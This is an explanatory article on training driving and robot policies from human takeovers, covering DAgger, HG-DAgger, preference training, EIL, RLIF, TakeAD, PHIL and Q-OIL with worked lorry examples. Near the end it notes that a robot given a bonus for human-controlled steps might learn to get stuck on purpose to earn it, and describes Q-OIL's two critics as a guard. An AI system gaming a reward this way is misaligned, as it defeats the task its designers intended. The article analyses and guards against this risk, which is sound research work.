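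The method assumes that the car would have gone on repeating the same action and that the person would have made the same correction in every predicted position. Nobody observes either of these things. To show what is at stake in choosing *L*, Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap in performance between the person and the trained policy is at most of the order of

√(*ε* + *δ*<sub>pref</sub>) + *δ*<sub>dist</sub>

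Here *ε* is the error left over from training, *δ*<sub>pref</sub> measures how far the copied corrections differ from what the person would really have done, and *δ*<sub>dist</sub> measures how far the situations in the pairs differ from those the policy gets into. A longer horizon covers more of those situations, which lowers *δ*<sub>dist</sub>, but it also applies each correction further from where the person made it, which raises *δ*<sub>pref</sub>.

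The formula doesn't give the best value of *L*, because nobody can calculate *δ*<sub>pref</sub> without knowing what the person would have done. Cai and colleagues tried several values and found that 4, or 0.4 seconds, worked best for driving. They also used 4 for a simulated robot wiping a table, and 6 for one fitting a ring over a peg.

With people supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 steps of training, of which people had controlled about 2,900. The best competing method reached 46% and needed about 4,900 steps of human control. When a trained program supervised instead of a person, removing the preference pairs reduced the success rate from 81% to 42%.

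The five participants were students with driving licences and experience of video games, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. The researchers told them to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, and to put safe completion before their personal preferences. They could see where the car was heading, so they could step in before it got there. Early intervention suits a method that carries corrections forward, but drivers on a real road usually have no such preview. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

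### Reaching back before a takeover

Huang and colleagues apply corrections to the moments before the takeover instead. Their study builds on the earlier one, and Zhou worked on both. The researchers say carrying corrections forward "breaks down on physical wheelchairs" because reaction time, system delays and the chair's momentum all make takeovers late. They don't report testing the forward method on the chair, so this is a plausible argument but not an experimental finding.

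Their data came from one person, who travelled in the chair for almost five hours over five trips and took control with the joystick 1,117 times. These takeovers lasted 0.48 hours in total, or about a second and a half each. The researchers left out takeovers at junctions and crossings, detours, and stops of more than five seconds. They set aside 121 takeovers for testing.

For each remaining takeover, a program turns the user's recovery into a smooth reference path, using a procedure the researchers developed from ideal paths they had marked by hand. From each position the chair passed through in the preceding four seconds, the program then draws a curve that joins the reference path as soon as the chair can do so without turning too sharply. The curve matches the chair's position, heading and rate of turn at both ends. It becomes the preferred path for that position, and the path the chair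 had planned becomes the rejected one.

Before the model had learned from any takeovers, the average error in its predicted path was 0.173 metres on the takeovers set aside for testing. Training on takeovers without these backward corrections raised the error to 0.208 metres, while training on the same takeovers with the corrections lowered it to 0.161 metres. On this measure, the takeovers were useful only when the researchers corrected for the delay.

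The results on the street are less clear. The distance travelled per takeover rose from 29.2 to 57.4 metres on a 1.6 km route, but only from 20.9 to 21.7 metres on a 2.8 km route. On the shorter route, the user made 27 fewer takeovers. Corrections to the left fell by 23, while corrections to the right stayed at 12. This suggests that training may mostly have removed a tendency to keep too far right, which most users would presumably have wanted fixed. With only one user, the study can't show whether the method learns individual tastes.

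### One takeover under both methods

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards the parked lorry. This time it stays in its lane too long.

| Time | Distance to lorry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 60 m | The car is driving well |
| 1.0 s | 50 m | The driver would start to move out here, but the car goes straight on |
| 2.2 s | 38 m | The driver notices |
| 3.5 s | 25 m | The driver gives up waiting for the car to move out |
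| 4.0 s | 20 m | The driver turns the wheel, and the log records a takeover |
| 4.0–4.8 s | | The driver steers too sharply and straightens up |
| 4.8–8.0 s | | The driver passes the lorry smoothly and hands back control |

The fault began three seconds before the takeover. The driver took 1.2 seconds to notice it, waited another 1.3 seconds and needed half a second to act.

With ten steps a second and *L* set to 4, the forward method first marks the driver's sharp turn as better than going straight on at 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 metres from the lorry. It makes five such comparisons at each of the 40 steps of the takeover, which gives 200 pairs. The 40 pairs from the first 0.8 seconds are all based on steering that was too sharp. The car learns to swerve when it is already close to a lorry, but learns nothing about moving out at 50 metres.

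The backward method, with a four-second window, starts at 60 metres. Suppose its curves join the driver's path level with the back of the lorry, where the car is 1.5 metres further out. A curve that starts 50 metres away moves out by an average of 3 cm per metre travelled, which is gentle and close to what the driver wanted. One that starts 20 metres away has to move out by 7.5 cm per metre. At ten observations a second, the window contains 40 pairs, but ten of them come from the first second, when the car was driving well. Training on those ten makes the car start moving out a little too early.

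Changing the windows makes different things go wrong:

| Window | Where the corrections apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, 0.1 s | 20–19 m from the lorry | The car learns to swerve at one spot and may repeat the mistake just beyond it |
| Forward, 2 s | 20–0 m | The last corrections apply when the car would already be hitting the lorry, so the driver's steering would no longer help |
| Backward, 1 s | 30–20 m | The car learns to move out at 30 m and misses the first two seconds of the fault |
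| Backward, 8 s | 100–20 m | Five of the eight seconds show good driving, and the car learns to drift towards the oncoming lane far too early |

A three-second backward window would be perfect here, but the developer wouldn't know that from the log, and it would be wrong for other takeovers. Suppose the car brakes for no reason at 3.6 seconds and the driver presses the accelerator at 4.0. The same four-second window would contain 36 observations of good driving and four of the fault. If a driver has a reliable preview and steps in before anything has gone wrong, the forward method makes more sense.

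### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues deal with varying delays by asking the person to rate how late each intervention was on a four-point scale, either after the intervention or once all the driving is over. A 1 means the car had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or could no longer be saved. People find such coarse ratings easier to give than exact times.

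The method then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in an intervention should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the person was no more tolerant during the stretch without an intervention. An action that appears in many acceptable stretches therefore tends to get a low cost, even if it also came shortly before a takeover. Performance was poor when Zhu and colleagues instead treated all 30 steps before an intervention as bad.

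On a simulated motorway, the resulting car crashed or broke the rules of the simulation in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for a method that only copied the corrections. *Expert Intervention Learning*, which penalises the moments just before an intervention, failed in every drive. Part of the new method's advantage came from additional unsupervised driving. Without it, the method failed in 50% of drives. When the researchers replaced the ratings with rough values set in advance, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. At a simulated junction, the advantage over copying was much smaller, with the new method failing in 40% of drives and copying in 45%.

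A driver could give similar ratings by watching a few clips after a trip, or could stop each clip where the car began to go wrong. The driver should also be able to say that the car never went wrong, because when someone takes over out of needless doubt, any window marks good driving as rejected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their training treats all takeovers alike and doesn't separate the user's preferences from corrections of faults. Before marking any part of the approach to the lorry as rejected, a developer could use the recorded plan to simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. If the simulated car passes the lorry much as the driver did, the takeover shouldn't produce any preference pairs.

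## Learning from what the person did after stepping in

Once a developer has both the system's plan and the person's action, the simplest way to use them is to train the system to copy the person. More recent methods train it to prefer the person's action to its own. Either way, the developer assumes the person did what the system should do.

### How small errors add up

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how badly a policy can do once its small errors lead it into situations its examples don't cover.

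Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps and, in the situations the expert meets, the policy departs from the expert it is copying with probability *ε* at each step. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into situations the policy hasn't learned to handle, and every later step is a mistake too. There are *T* chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to up to *T* bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps can reach about *T*²*ε*.

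Suppose the policy has the same error rate in the situations it gets into by itself, and any single mistake adds at most *u* bad steps if the expert then takes over. The limit is then *uTε*, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

With ten decisions a second, an error rate of 0.001 and a *u* of 3, the limits for a ten-second drive are 10 bad steps under ordinary copying and 0.3 under the better condition. For a twenty-second drive they are 40 and 0.6. These limits describe the worst case, and most drives would go much better. The smaller limit depends on the car being able to recover from mistakes. If one mistake can put the car into the back of the lorry, *u* may be as large as *T*, which would make the two limits equal.

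Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy on the situations it gets into:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to copy them.
2. Let the policy act, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with what they would have done there.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train the policy again.
4. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best in validation.

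During the second step, the system can also sometimes carry out the expert's choice instead of the policy's, which keeps a bad early policy out of situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. With ordinary copying, extra laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained by ordinary copying often got stuck against one. DAgger's policy eventually learned to get free, because its training data included those positions.

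Later theory suggests the advantage is more conditional. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth, even one that can question the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that ordinary copying with a suitable training loss can have guarantees that don't worsen with the length of the task, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. But people often aren't that consistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that they also act on what they remember, so they may do different things in what looks to the system like the same situation.

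### Letting the person decide when to take control

DAgger is awkward to use with a human expert. A driver who labels actions while the policy steers gets no response from the car when they turn the wheel. If control switches randomly between the driver and the policy, the car seems to lag. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this to aviation, where pilots who sense they have lost some control tend to overcorrect. Labels collected this way may not show how the driver would normally drive.

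In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches the policy drive, takes over when they think it has become unsafe, and keeps full control until they hand it back. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. People already supervise partly automated cars in much the same way, and most later methods that learn from takeovers have kept this arrangement.

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a task much like the parked lorry example. A car had to weave between stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. They first trained a policy on 10,000 actions by a human driver, then refined it over five rounds. In the final round the driver supplied fewer corrections than planned, because the policy was already avoiding trouble. They also tried the method on a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and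 never left the road, while the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained by ordinary copying had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that the real car was driven too little for these results to be more than a sign of promise.

HG-DAgger counts each recorded action equally, which becomes a problem once a robot is in regular use and most of the record is routine. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, address this with a system called Sirius, which gives each recorded action a weight and trains the policy to maximise

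the sum of *w* × log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and *w* is the action's weight. Sirius gives high weights to what people did during interventions and low weights to what the robot did just before them.

Suppose a person was in control for 80 of the 1,000 moments in a log. To make those 80 count for half of the training, the developer must give each one about 11.5 times the weight of a routine moment. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. They also found that the robot could discard 85% of its stored experience without performing worse, as long as it chose sensibly what to keep.

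A low weight stops the policy from learning much from the robot's action before a takeover. But it doesn't teach the policy to avoid that action, which may still be common in the older data.

### From copying to comparing

A preference pair includes the system's rejected action, *a*⁻, as well as the person's preferred one, *a*⁺, so training can also teach the policy what to avoid.

A common way to train on preferences comes from language models, where people choose between two answers to the same question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss (a number that training tries to reduce) that works directly on such pairs:

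loss = −log *σ*( *β* × [ log( *π*(*a*⁺) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*a*⁺) ) − log( *π*(*a*⁻) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*a*⁻) ) ] )

Here *π* is the policy in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference policy, usually a copy of *π* made before this training began. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the model of the takeover decision, but *β* now controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference.

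*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the formula starts from a policy that maximizes reward without straying too far from the reference. For such a policy, the reward of an action equals *β* times the logarithm of *π*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>, plus a term that is the same for every action in that situation. This term cancels out when the method compares two actions, so the developer can train on preferences without first building a separate reward model.

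Suppose the driver moves out early for the lorry when the car had planned to go straight on. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. After some training, the logarithm for the driver's action is +0.2, meaning that action is 22% more probable than before training. The logarithm for the car's plan is −0.3, meaning the plan is 26% less probable. With *β* set to 1, the difference is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, *σ*(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47.

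The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If they were −0.2 and −0.7, the loss would still be 0.47, even though the driver's action would have become less probable than before. The policy might then be moving towards some other action that nobody has demonstrated. This is a good reason to use both comparing and copying, as most methods for robots and cars do.

### TakeAD and its automated expert

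Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, combine DAgger with preference training for a policy that turns camera images into driving commands. They say that developers should be able to learn from drivers' takeovers, but that almost no such data is public. Their expert is therefore PDM-Lite, a program that follows hand-written rules and reads the exact positions of vehicles and the state of traffic signals from the simulator.

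PDM-Lite runs alongside the policy and takes over if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. It then drives for exactly two seconds. The researchers collected these takeovers in scenario types where the policy was already doing badly, and discarded the few in which PDM-Lite crashed, left the route or got stuck.

Each round of training begins with DAgger, which trains the policy to copy PDM-Lite's actions along with the original demonstrations. The preference stage follows, using only the latest takeovers. The paper calls this stage direct preference optimisation, but it uses SimPO, a variant with no reference policy. The preferred action is PDM-Lite's, and the rejected action is the one to which the policy currently assigns the highest probability. Once the policy ranks PDM-Lite's action first, the loss for that moment is zero, so that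 moment no longer changes the policy.

In the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, the share of 220 test routes that the car completed on time and without violations rose from 25.4% to 40.8%. PDM-Lite completed 83.5%. The gains stopped after the fourth round. The researchers attribute this to the underlying policy, which can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

The researchers also tested the stages separately. DAgger alone raised the success rate to 29.8%, preference training alone to 33.2%, and the two together to 34.9%. Preference training therefore seems to have helped more than DAgger. But the combination succeeded on only about four more routes than preference training alone, which could easily be chance, so the evidence for needing both stages is weak.

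TakeAD shows that a policy can learn from takeovers by PDM-Lite, an expert that acts consistently, never gets distracted, and has access to the position of every object. It can't show how well the method would work with people, who lack all three advantages. PDM-Lite's takeovers also don't reflect preferences in the usual sense, such as a feeling that a gap is too small.

### Showing the operator the next movement

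In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (November 2026), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues tried preference training with a person correcting a real robot arm. Their method, PHIL, gives the operator a headset that shows the arm's planned movement as coloured trails in the room. The preview covers the next 30 actions, or one and a half seconds, and updates every half second. The operator can therefore take over before the arm makes a mistake, such as heading for a pot without first picking up a carrot.

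While the operator is in control, the policy keeps making plans and the headset keeps displaying them. PHIL records each of these plans as a rejected action and pairs it with the 30 actions the robot then carried out from the same position. PHIL assumes that the operator accepts the plan on display when they let go, so it doesn't record that plan as rejected.

This removes some of the guesswork in methods that carry corrections forwards or backwards to other moments, because the policy actually proposed the rejected movement and the robot made the preferred one from the same place. The operator also knows what the arm is about to do, which was one of the conditions for treating a takeover as faithful evidence. But PHIL counts a plan as rejected because the operator is still holding on, so an operator who takes a second to notice that the plan is now fine may leave one or two good plans marked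 as rejected.

Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on household tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise, the average success rate was 70.3% for PHIL and 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a larger pretrained model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. But the HG-DAgger operators had no preview, so the two groups differed in both the timing of the corrections and the training method.

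Another experiment separated the two. The table gives the diffusion policy's success rates over 25 attempts, with five episodes of corrections in each condition. "Early" corrections came from operators with the preview, and "late" ones came from operators without it. "Mixed" data combined two early episodes with three late ones.

| Task | Copying, late | Copying, early | Copying, mixed | Comparing, late | Comparing, early | Comparing, mixed |
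|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Cook a carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 52% | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Learning from preference pairs worked much better than copying when the corrections came early, but somewhat worse when they came late. Copying from mixed data did almost as well as PHIL's full method. A developer without a preview might therefore do better to copy the corrections than to make preference pairs from them.

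The failure with mixed data is the most striking result, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain it. The pairs may have contradicted each other. After a late correction, the preferred movement may be to back away from the towel, while after an early one, from nearly the same position, it may be to go forward and grasp it. Training on comparisons may then teach the policy to avoid both movements, whereas a policy trained to copy the corrections can learn to do either. However, each condition used only five episodes of corrections, so an unlucky set could also have lowered the scores.

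### Whether the person wants the system to do the same

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume only that the person preferred the correction to what the robot was about to do, not that the correction was ideal. They point out that it may be just an acceptable way out of trouble. They studied 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects.

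The researchers matched 30 points on each corrected path with 30 on the path it replaced, and trained a model to score the corrected point higher each time. The scores let them infer fairly accurately where the object was meant to go. They trained another model on the robot's behaviour leading up to each takeover, assuming that it had been getting steadily worse. This model was nearly as good at finding the goal and better at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. The weaker assumption is therefore enough to recover a task's goal. However, Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the scores to train a robot, and the experimenters set the goal themselves, whereas how much of a gap to leave beside a lorry is a matter of taste.

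Even a correct comparison can mislead a developer about what the person wants. Suppose the driver brakes 10 metres behind the lorry at 10 metres per second and only just stops, which takes a deceleration of 5 m/s², enough to throw a bag off the seat. Starting to brake at 50 metres would have taken 1 m/s². At 10 metres, the driver preferred braking hard to hitting the lorry, but they would much rather have been in a car that slowed down earlier. The developer should keep the record, because a car that ends up 10 metres behind a lorry does need to brake hard, but it isn't evidence of how the driver likes to approach one.

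Too many such records can also change how a system behaves when nothing is wrong. In the household tasks, robots trained on late corrections often made recovery movements they didn't need, such as backing off from an object they could have picked up. Robots trained on early corrections did this about a tenth as often.

Clumsy recoveries are a greater problem when the system learns by copying the driver than when it learns from comparisons. If the driver swerves round the lorry and then straightens up, the swerve is better than hitting the lorry but a poor example of how to pass one. A preference pair only requires the swerve to be better than the collision. Even so, preference training usually makes the swerve more probable, and it can't teach the car a smoother path that isn't in the data. The developer could leave the first second after the takeover out of the examples to copy, or use the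 later, steadier part of the driver's path as the preferred one.

Sometimes the system's plan was as good as what the person did. A driver who takes over because of a cyclist may then pass a lorry leaving 1.6 metres where the car had planned 1.5. If every moment of the takeover becomes a preference pair, the car learns that 1.5 metres was wrong. Training the car to copy the driver can also fail when there is more than one good option. If the driver sometimes waits behind the lorry and sometimes pulls out at once, a policy that averages the two will creep halfway into the oncoming lane.

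The simplest remedy is to make a pair only when the two actions differ enough for the driver to care. TakeAD similarly ignores small differences in steering, but its threshold is meant to catch dangerous driving and would be too coarse to capture a driver's tastes. Another option is to record the pair as a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the loss for this, but someone still has to decide which pairs are ties.

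The assumption can fail even when the driver has plenty of time and drives well. The studies of driving style found that many people want an automated car to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves. A driver who is tired of waiting may take over and pass the lorry at 50 km/h, then be alarmed when the car does the same a week later. The takeover shows that they wanted the car to get moving, but the speed they chose is weaker evidence of how fast they want the car to go.

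### Takeovers that the system requests

All these methods except TakeAD rely on a person to notice that something is wrong. Kelly and colleagues accept that theirs is unsuitable where people can't spot and respond to danger quickly. The alternative is for the system to ask for help.

One common signal of doubt is disagreement between networks. HG-DAgger trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their answers differ. It records this doubt whenever a person takes over, and sets a threshold at the average for the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained car collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations where its doubt was above the threshold as when it started in those where it was below. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a car could use such a threshold to decide when to give up control, so human takeovers could teach it when to request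 one.

However, a system's uncertainty can be low even when it is in danger. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan show a simulated car heading the wrong way with low uncertainty, and argue that uncertainty can fall after a few visits to a dangerous place. They also tried a model trained to predict when people step in, but it requested help when the car was already safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

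Their own method trains a separate program to decide when to request a takeover. After each request, the person judges whether it was needed, drives for a fixed time, and says whether they drove better or worse than last time. The car doesn't copy any of this driving, because the person may be tired, new to the controls or working over a slow connection. It learns only that whatever it did just before the request was bad. This keeps it from learning clumsy recoveries, but also from learning good ones. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues instead let the operator decide when to take over, because they wanted the robot's tasks to succeed every time.

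Drivers who respond to a takeover request may also have been looking elsewhere. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, describes 1,143 takeovers in which drivers' average response time ranged from 0.83 seconds for one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds for another. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 8 metres in the shorter time and 31 in the longer. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes sooner, and that drivers with less spare mental capacity took longer to take over.

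Those findings may not apply to drivers who step in unprompted. In these cases there is often no takeover request to time from, so Wang and Zhou timed drivers' actions from the moment the assistance switched off. This shows how early the driver touched the controls, but not how long they had been worried.

The two kinds of takeover also justify different training. Suppose low sun dazzles the car's camera, and the car asks for help 40 metres from the lorry. The driver takes over two and a half seconds later, with 15 metres left, and passes with a gap of two metres. The driver was responding to the car's request and may not have known what the car planned to do. They may have left two metres only because they had no time to judge the distance. The developer can use the steady part of this drive to teach the car how to pass a lorry in low sun, but shouldn't mark the car's plan as rejected or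 conclude that this driver likes a two-metre gap.

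## Learning from the fact that someone stepped in

Hard braking just before a collision is a poor example for a car to copy, but a person's decision to brake still suggests that the car should have done something else earlier. People are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. Some training methods therefore learn from the decision to take over and rely less on the corrective action.

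### Marking what was good enough

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the person supervising a robot tolerates its behavior up to a limit. The person leaves the robot alone while it stays within that limit, even if they would have acted differently. When it goes beyond the limit, they take over, bring it back within the limit and return control to it.

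Their method, EIL, uses this assumption to label the log. It marks the robot's actions as good enough, except those just before each takeover, which it marks as bad. It also treats the person's actions as examples to copy. If people usually need a moment to recover, the developer can mark the start of the recovery as bad too.

From these labels, EIL learns a cost for each action in each situation, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest cost. Good-enough actions must have a cost at or below a fixed threshold, and bad ones must be above it. Where the person was in control, their action must have a lower cost than any alternative. An action the person didn't interrupt only has to meet the threshold, so the robot can still replace it with a better one. EIL therefore infers less from the person's silence than a method that copies everything they allowed.

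Spencer and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of driving and retraining, at least one of the policies EIL trains has an average error close to that of the best single set of costs for all the data, even in the situations its own driving leads to. The proof requires a simple type of cost function, which rules out most neural networks. A version of the proof holds even if the only feedback is when someone pressed a stop button. But the guarantee only covers how well the policy matches the labels, so it doesn't account for the person stepping in needlessly or failing to step in when they should have.

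HG-DAgger has no such guarantee, because it learns only from what people do after taking over. Spencer and colleagues construct a small example in which a robot copies every recovery perfectly but keeps getting into the position that made the recovery necessary. Similarly, a car might learn exactly how its driver steers out 20 metres behind a parked lorry, yet still stay in its lane until it is 20 metres behind the next one. EIL marks the approach to the lorry as bad, so the car can learn to avoid it.

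The researchers tried both methods on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right-hand corner. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 recorded steps, compared with EIL's 1,120, but its car still weaved. On the researchers' measure of jerky steering, HG-DAgger scored 0.0217, EIL 0.0135 and the human driver 0.0114. HG-DAgger's examples were mostly abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving in between.

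The supervisor in this test had trained to step in at a consistent point, unlike ordinary drivers. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a program as the expert, and it often judged similar-looking positions very differently. With this expert, both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving at a mediocre level. Another simulation varied how readily the expert stepped in. The car learned poorly when the expert hardly ever intervened, and also when the expert intervened at the slightest fault, because the car then rarely had the chance to make a mistake.

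The developer also has to decide how long the bad stretch should be. Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps, or about three metres for their small car, because the car planned that far ahead. At ten steps a second, 15 steps last one and a half seconds. In the earlier lorry example, the car that stayed in its lane too long went wrong three seconds before the takeover, so EIL would mark the first half of its mistake as good enough. A poorly chosen length may be one reason EIL failed every drive in Zhu and colleagues' motorway simulation.

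### Turning a takeover into a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to choose a stretch in advance. It gives the robot a reward of −1 for the last step before each takeover and 0 for every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids the penalties. The developer doesn't have to write any other reward function, and the robot doesn't have to copy the person.

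Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier situations. It estimates the *value* of a situation, meaning the average total reward that follows it, with later rewards discounted. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. A situation that leads straight to a takeover has a value of −1, and one three steps earlier has −0.9³, or about −0.73. If only half the drives through that earlier situation end in a takeover, its value is about −0.36. The estimated value of a harmless situation can therefore recover after one unlucky takeover, provided the car often passes through it without another.

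The discount limits how far back the penalty reaches. In the lorry example, the mistake began about 30 steps before the takeover. The value at that point is only −0.04 with a discount of 0.9, but −0.74 with a discount of 0.99.

The penalty is useful only if people step in more often when the robot is doing badly. In their theory, Luo, Dong and colleagues assume that the person compares the robot's next action with their own, using some standard of quality. If the robot's action is worse by more than a margin *δ*, the person steps in with a fixed high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise, they step in with a probability of 0.05. The standard can be higher than the person's own skill, as with a passenger who can tell that a car is parking badly but couldn't park it better.

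Under these assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most

min(shortfall of the standard, shortfall of the person) + *δε* / (1 − *γ*)

Here *γ* is the discount and *ε* is the rate at which the trained policy's actions differ from the person's or from those the standard recommends, whichever is higher. The limit for DAgger has the same form, but its first term includes only the person's shortfall. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the person scores 60, and someone who followed the standard perfectly would score 90. The first term is then 10 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. RLIF's limit isn't always lower, because DAgger's *ε* counts only differences from the person's actions and so can be smaller.

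In simulations, RLIF did best when the supervisor had good judgement but poor control. When the task was to make a robot hop, the supervising program achieved only about 15% of a good score by itself, while RLIF reached 108% and HG-DAgger 25%. The timing of the interventions clearly helped. When the task was turning a pen in a robotic hand, RLIF averaged 78 if interventions followed poor actions and 35 if they came at random. But the simulated supervisors used a well-trained estimate of value to decide when to step in, and RLIF's performance fell when the researchers made that estimate worse.

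With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time. These tasks suit the method because a competent supervisor can easily see when the robot is going wrong. People find it harder to judge how close a car should pass to a lorry, and they disagree about it.

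### What people were reacting to

RLIF's theory assumes that people react to the robot's next action. *Q-OIL*, from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, tested this assumption. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They took over after progress had stalled or reversed, rather than after a single unusually bad action.

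According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the finding is less surprising. A simulated arm also can't hurt anyone, so fear was unlikely to influence their decisions. In a real car, a driver may brake for fear of hitting a lorry even when the car is making good progress.

The quality of the corrections is more worrying for methods that copy them. The researchers trained a separate policy to a high standard and used it to estimate how long each task would take after any action. On average, the task would take 3.16 times as long after a person's corrective action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as long for actions in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the corrections left the robot further from finishing than when the person took over. Depending on the participant,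 the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, so preference pairs that always favoured the person would often have been wrong.

Some corrections also followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned. For example, a person might move the arm to grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A robot that copies both may not perform either grasp properly.

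The researchers used the recordings to build a simulated supervisor that reacts to progress. If *V* is the value of a situation, the supervisor compares the present value with the value *k* steps earlier:

P(takeover) = *α* if *V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago) < *δ*, and *β* otherwise

In this model, *δ* is a threshold for progress, and *α* and *β* are takeover probabilities fitted to the human data. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1. So the fitted supervisor takes over mainly when the situation has become noticeably worse, not when the robot has merely stopped. With a discount of 0.99, a robot 35 steps from finishing would have to slip back to about 61 steps away to cross the threshold.

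This supervisor predicted human takeovers better than the alternatives, but not well. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the steps where a human intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. Only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had an intervention, compared with 11.4% for the other model.

The researchers also checked whether the simulated supervisor would lead a developer to the same choice of training method as real people would. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. The progress model produced the same order, a rank correlation of 1.0. The match is encouraging, but it rests on only six methods, two of them versions of *Q-OIL*'s own. If two neighbouring methods had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.94. A different group of four supervisors could easily have caused such a swap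 if any of the success rates were close.

### Giving the task its own reward

EIL and RLIF rely entirely on the person to learn what to avoid. Another approach lets people intervene while the robot learns from a separate measure of success. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an influential system of this kind, HIL-SERL. Before training, the developer collects 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains a classifier to recognise the finished task from camera images. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. An operator can take over with a 3D mouse, and the system adds the corrections to the robot's training data.

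A takeover carries no penalty in HIL-SERL. It helps because it brings the robot to successful outcomes that it might not have found by trial and error. After one to two and a half hours of training, robots almost always succeeded at tasks such as fitting a timing belt or whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. They succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

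*Q-OIL* adds a small bonus to the reward for each step the person controls. This encourages the robot to explore actions like the person's without treating them as ideal. The policy also copies the corrections, but with a low weight.

The bonus could easily backfire. Reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier situations, so the robot might learn that getting stuck is worthwhile because someone will then take over. The main experiments used a bonus of 0.025 per step, so 20 steps of human control would be worth up to 0.5, half as much as finishing the task.

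*Q-OIL* prevents this with two value estimates, which the researchers call critics. One critic learns only from the task's own reward. The other adds the bonus for the present action but takes its estimate of everything afterwards from the first:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + *γ* × (task value of the next situation)

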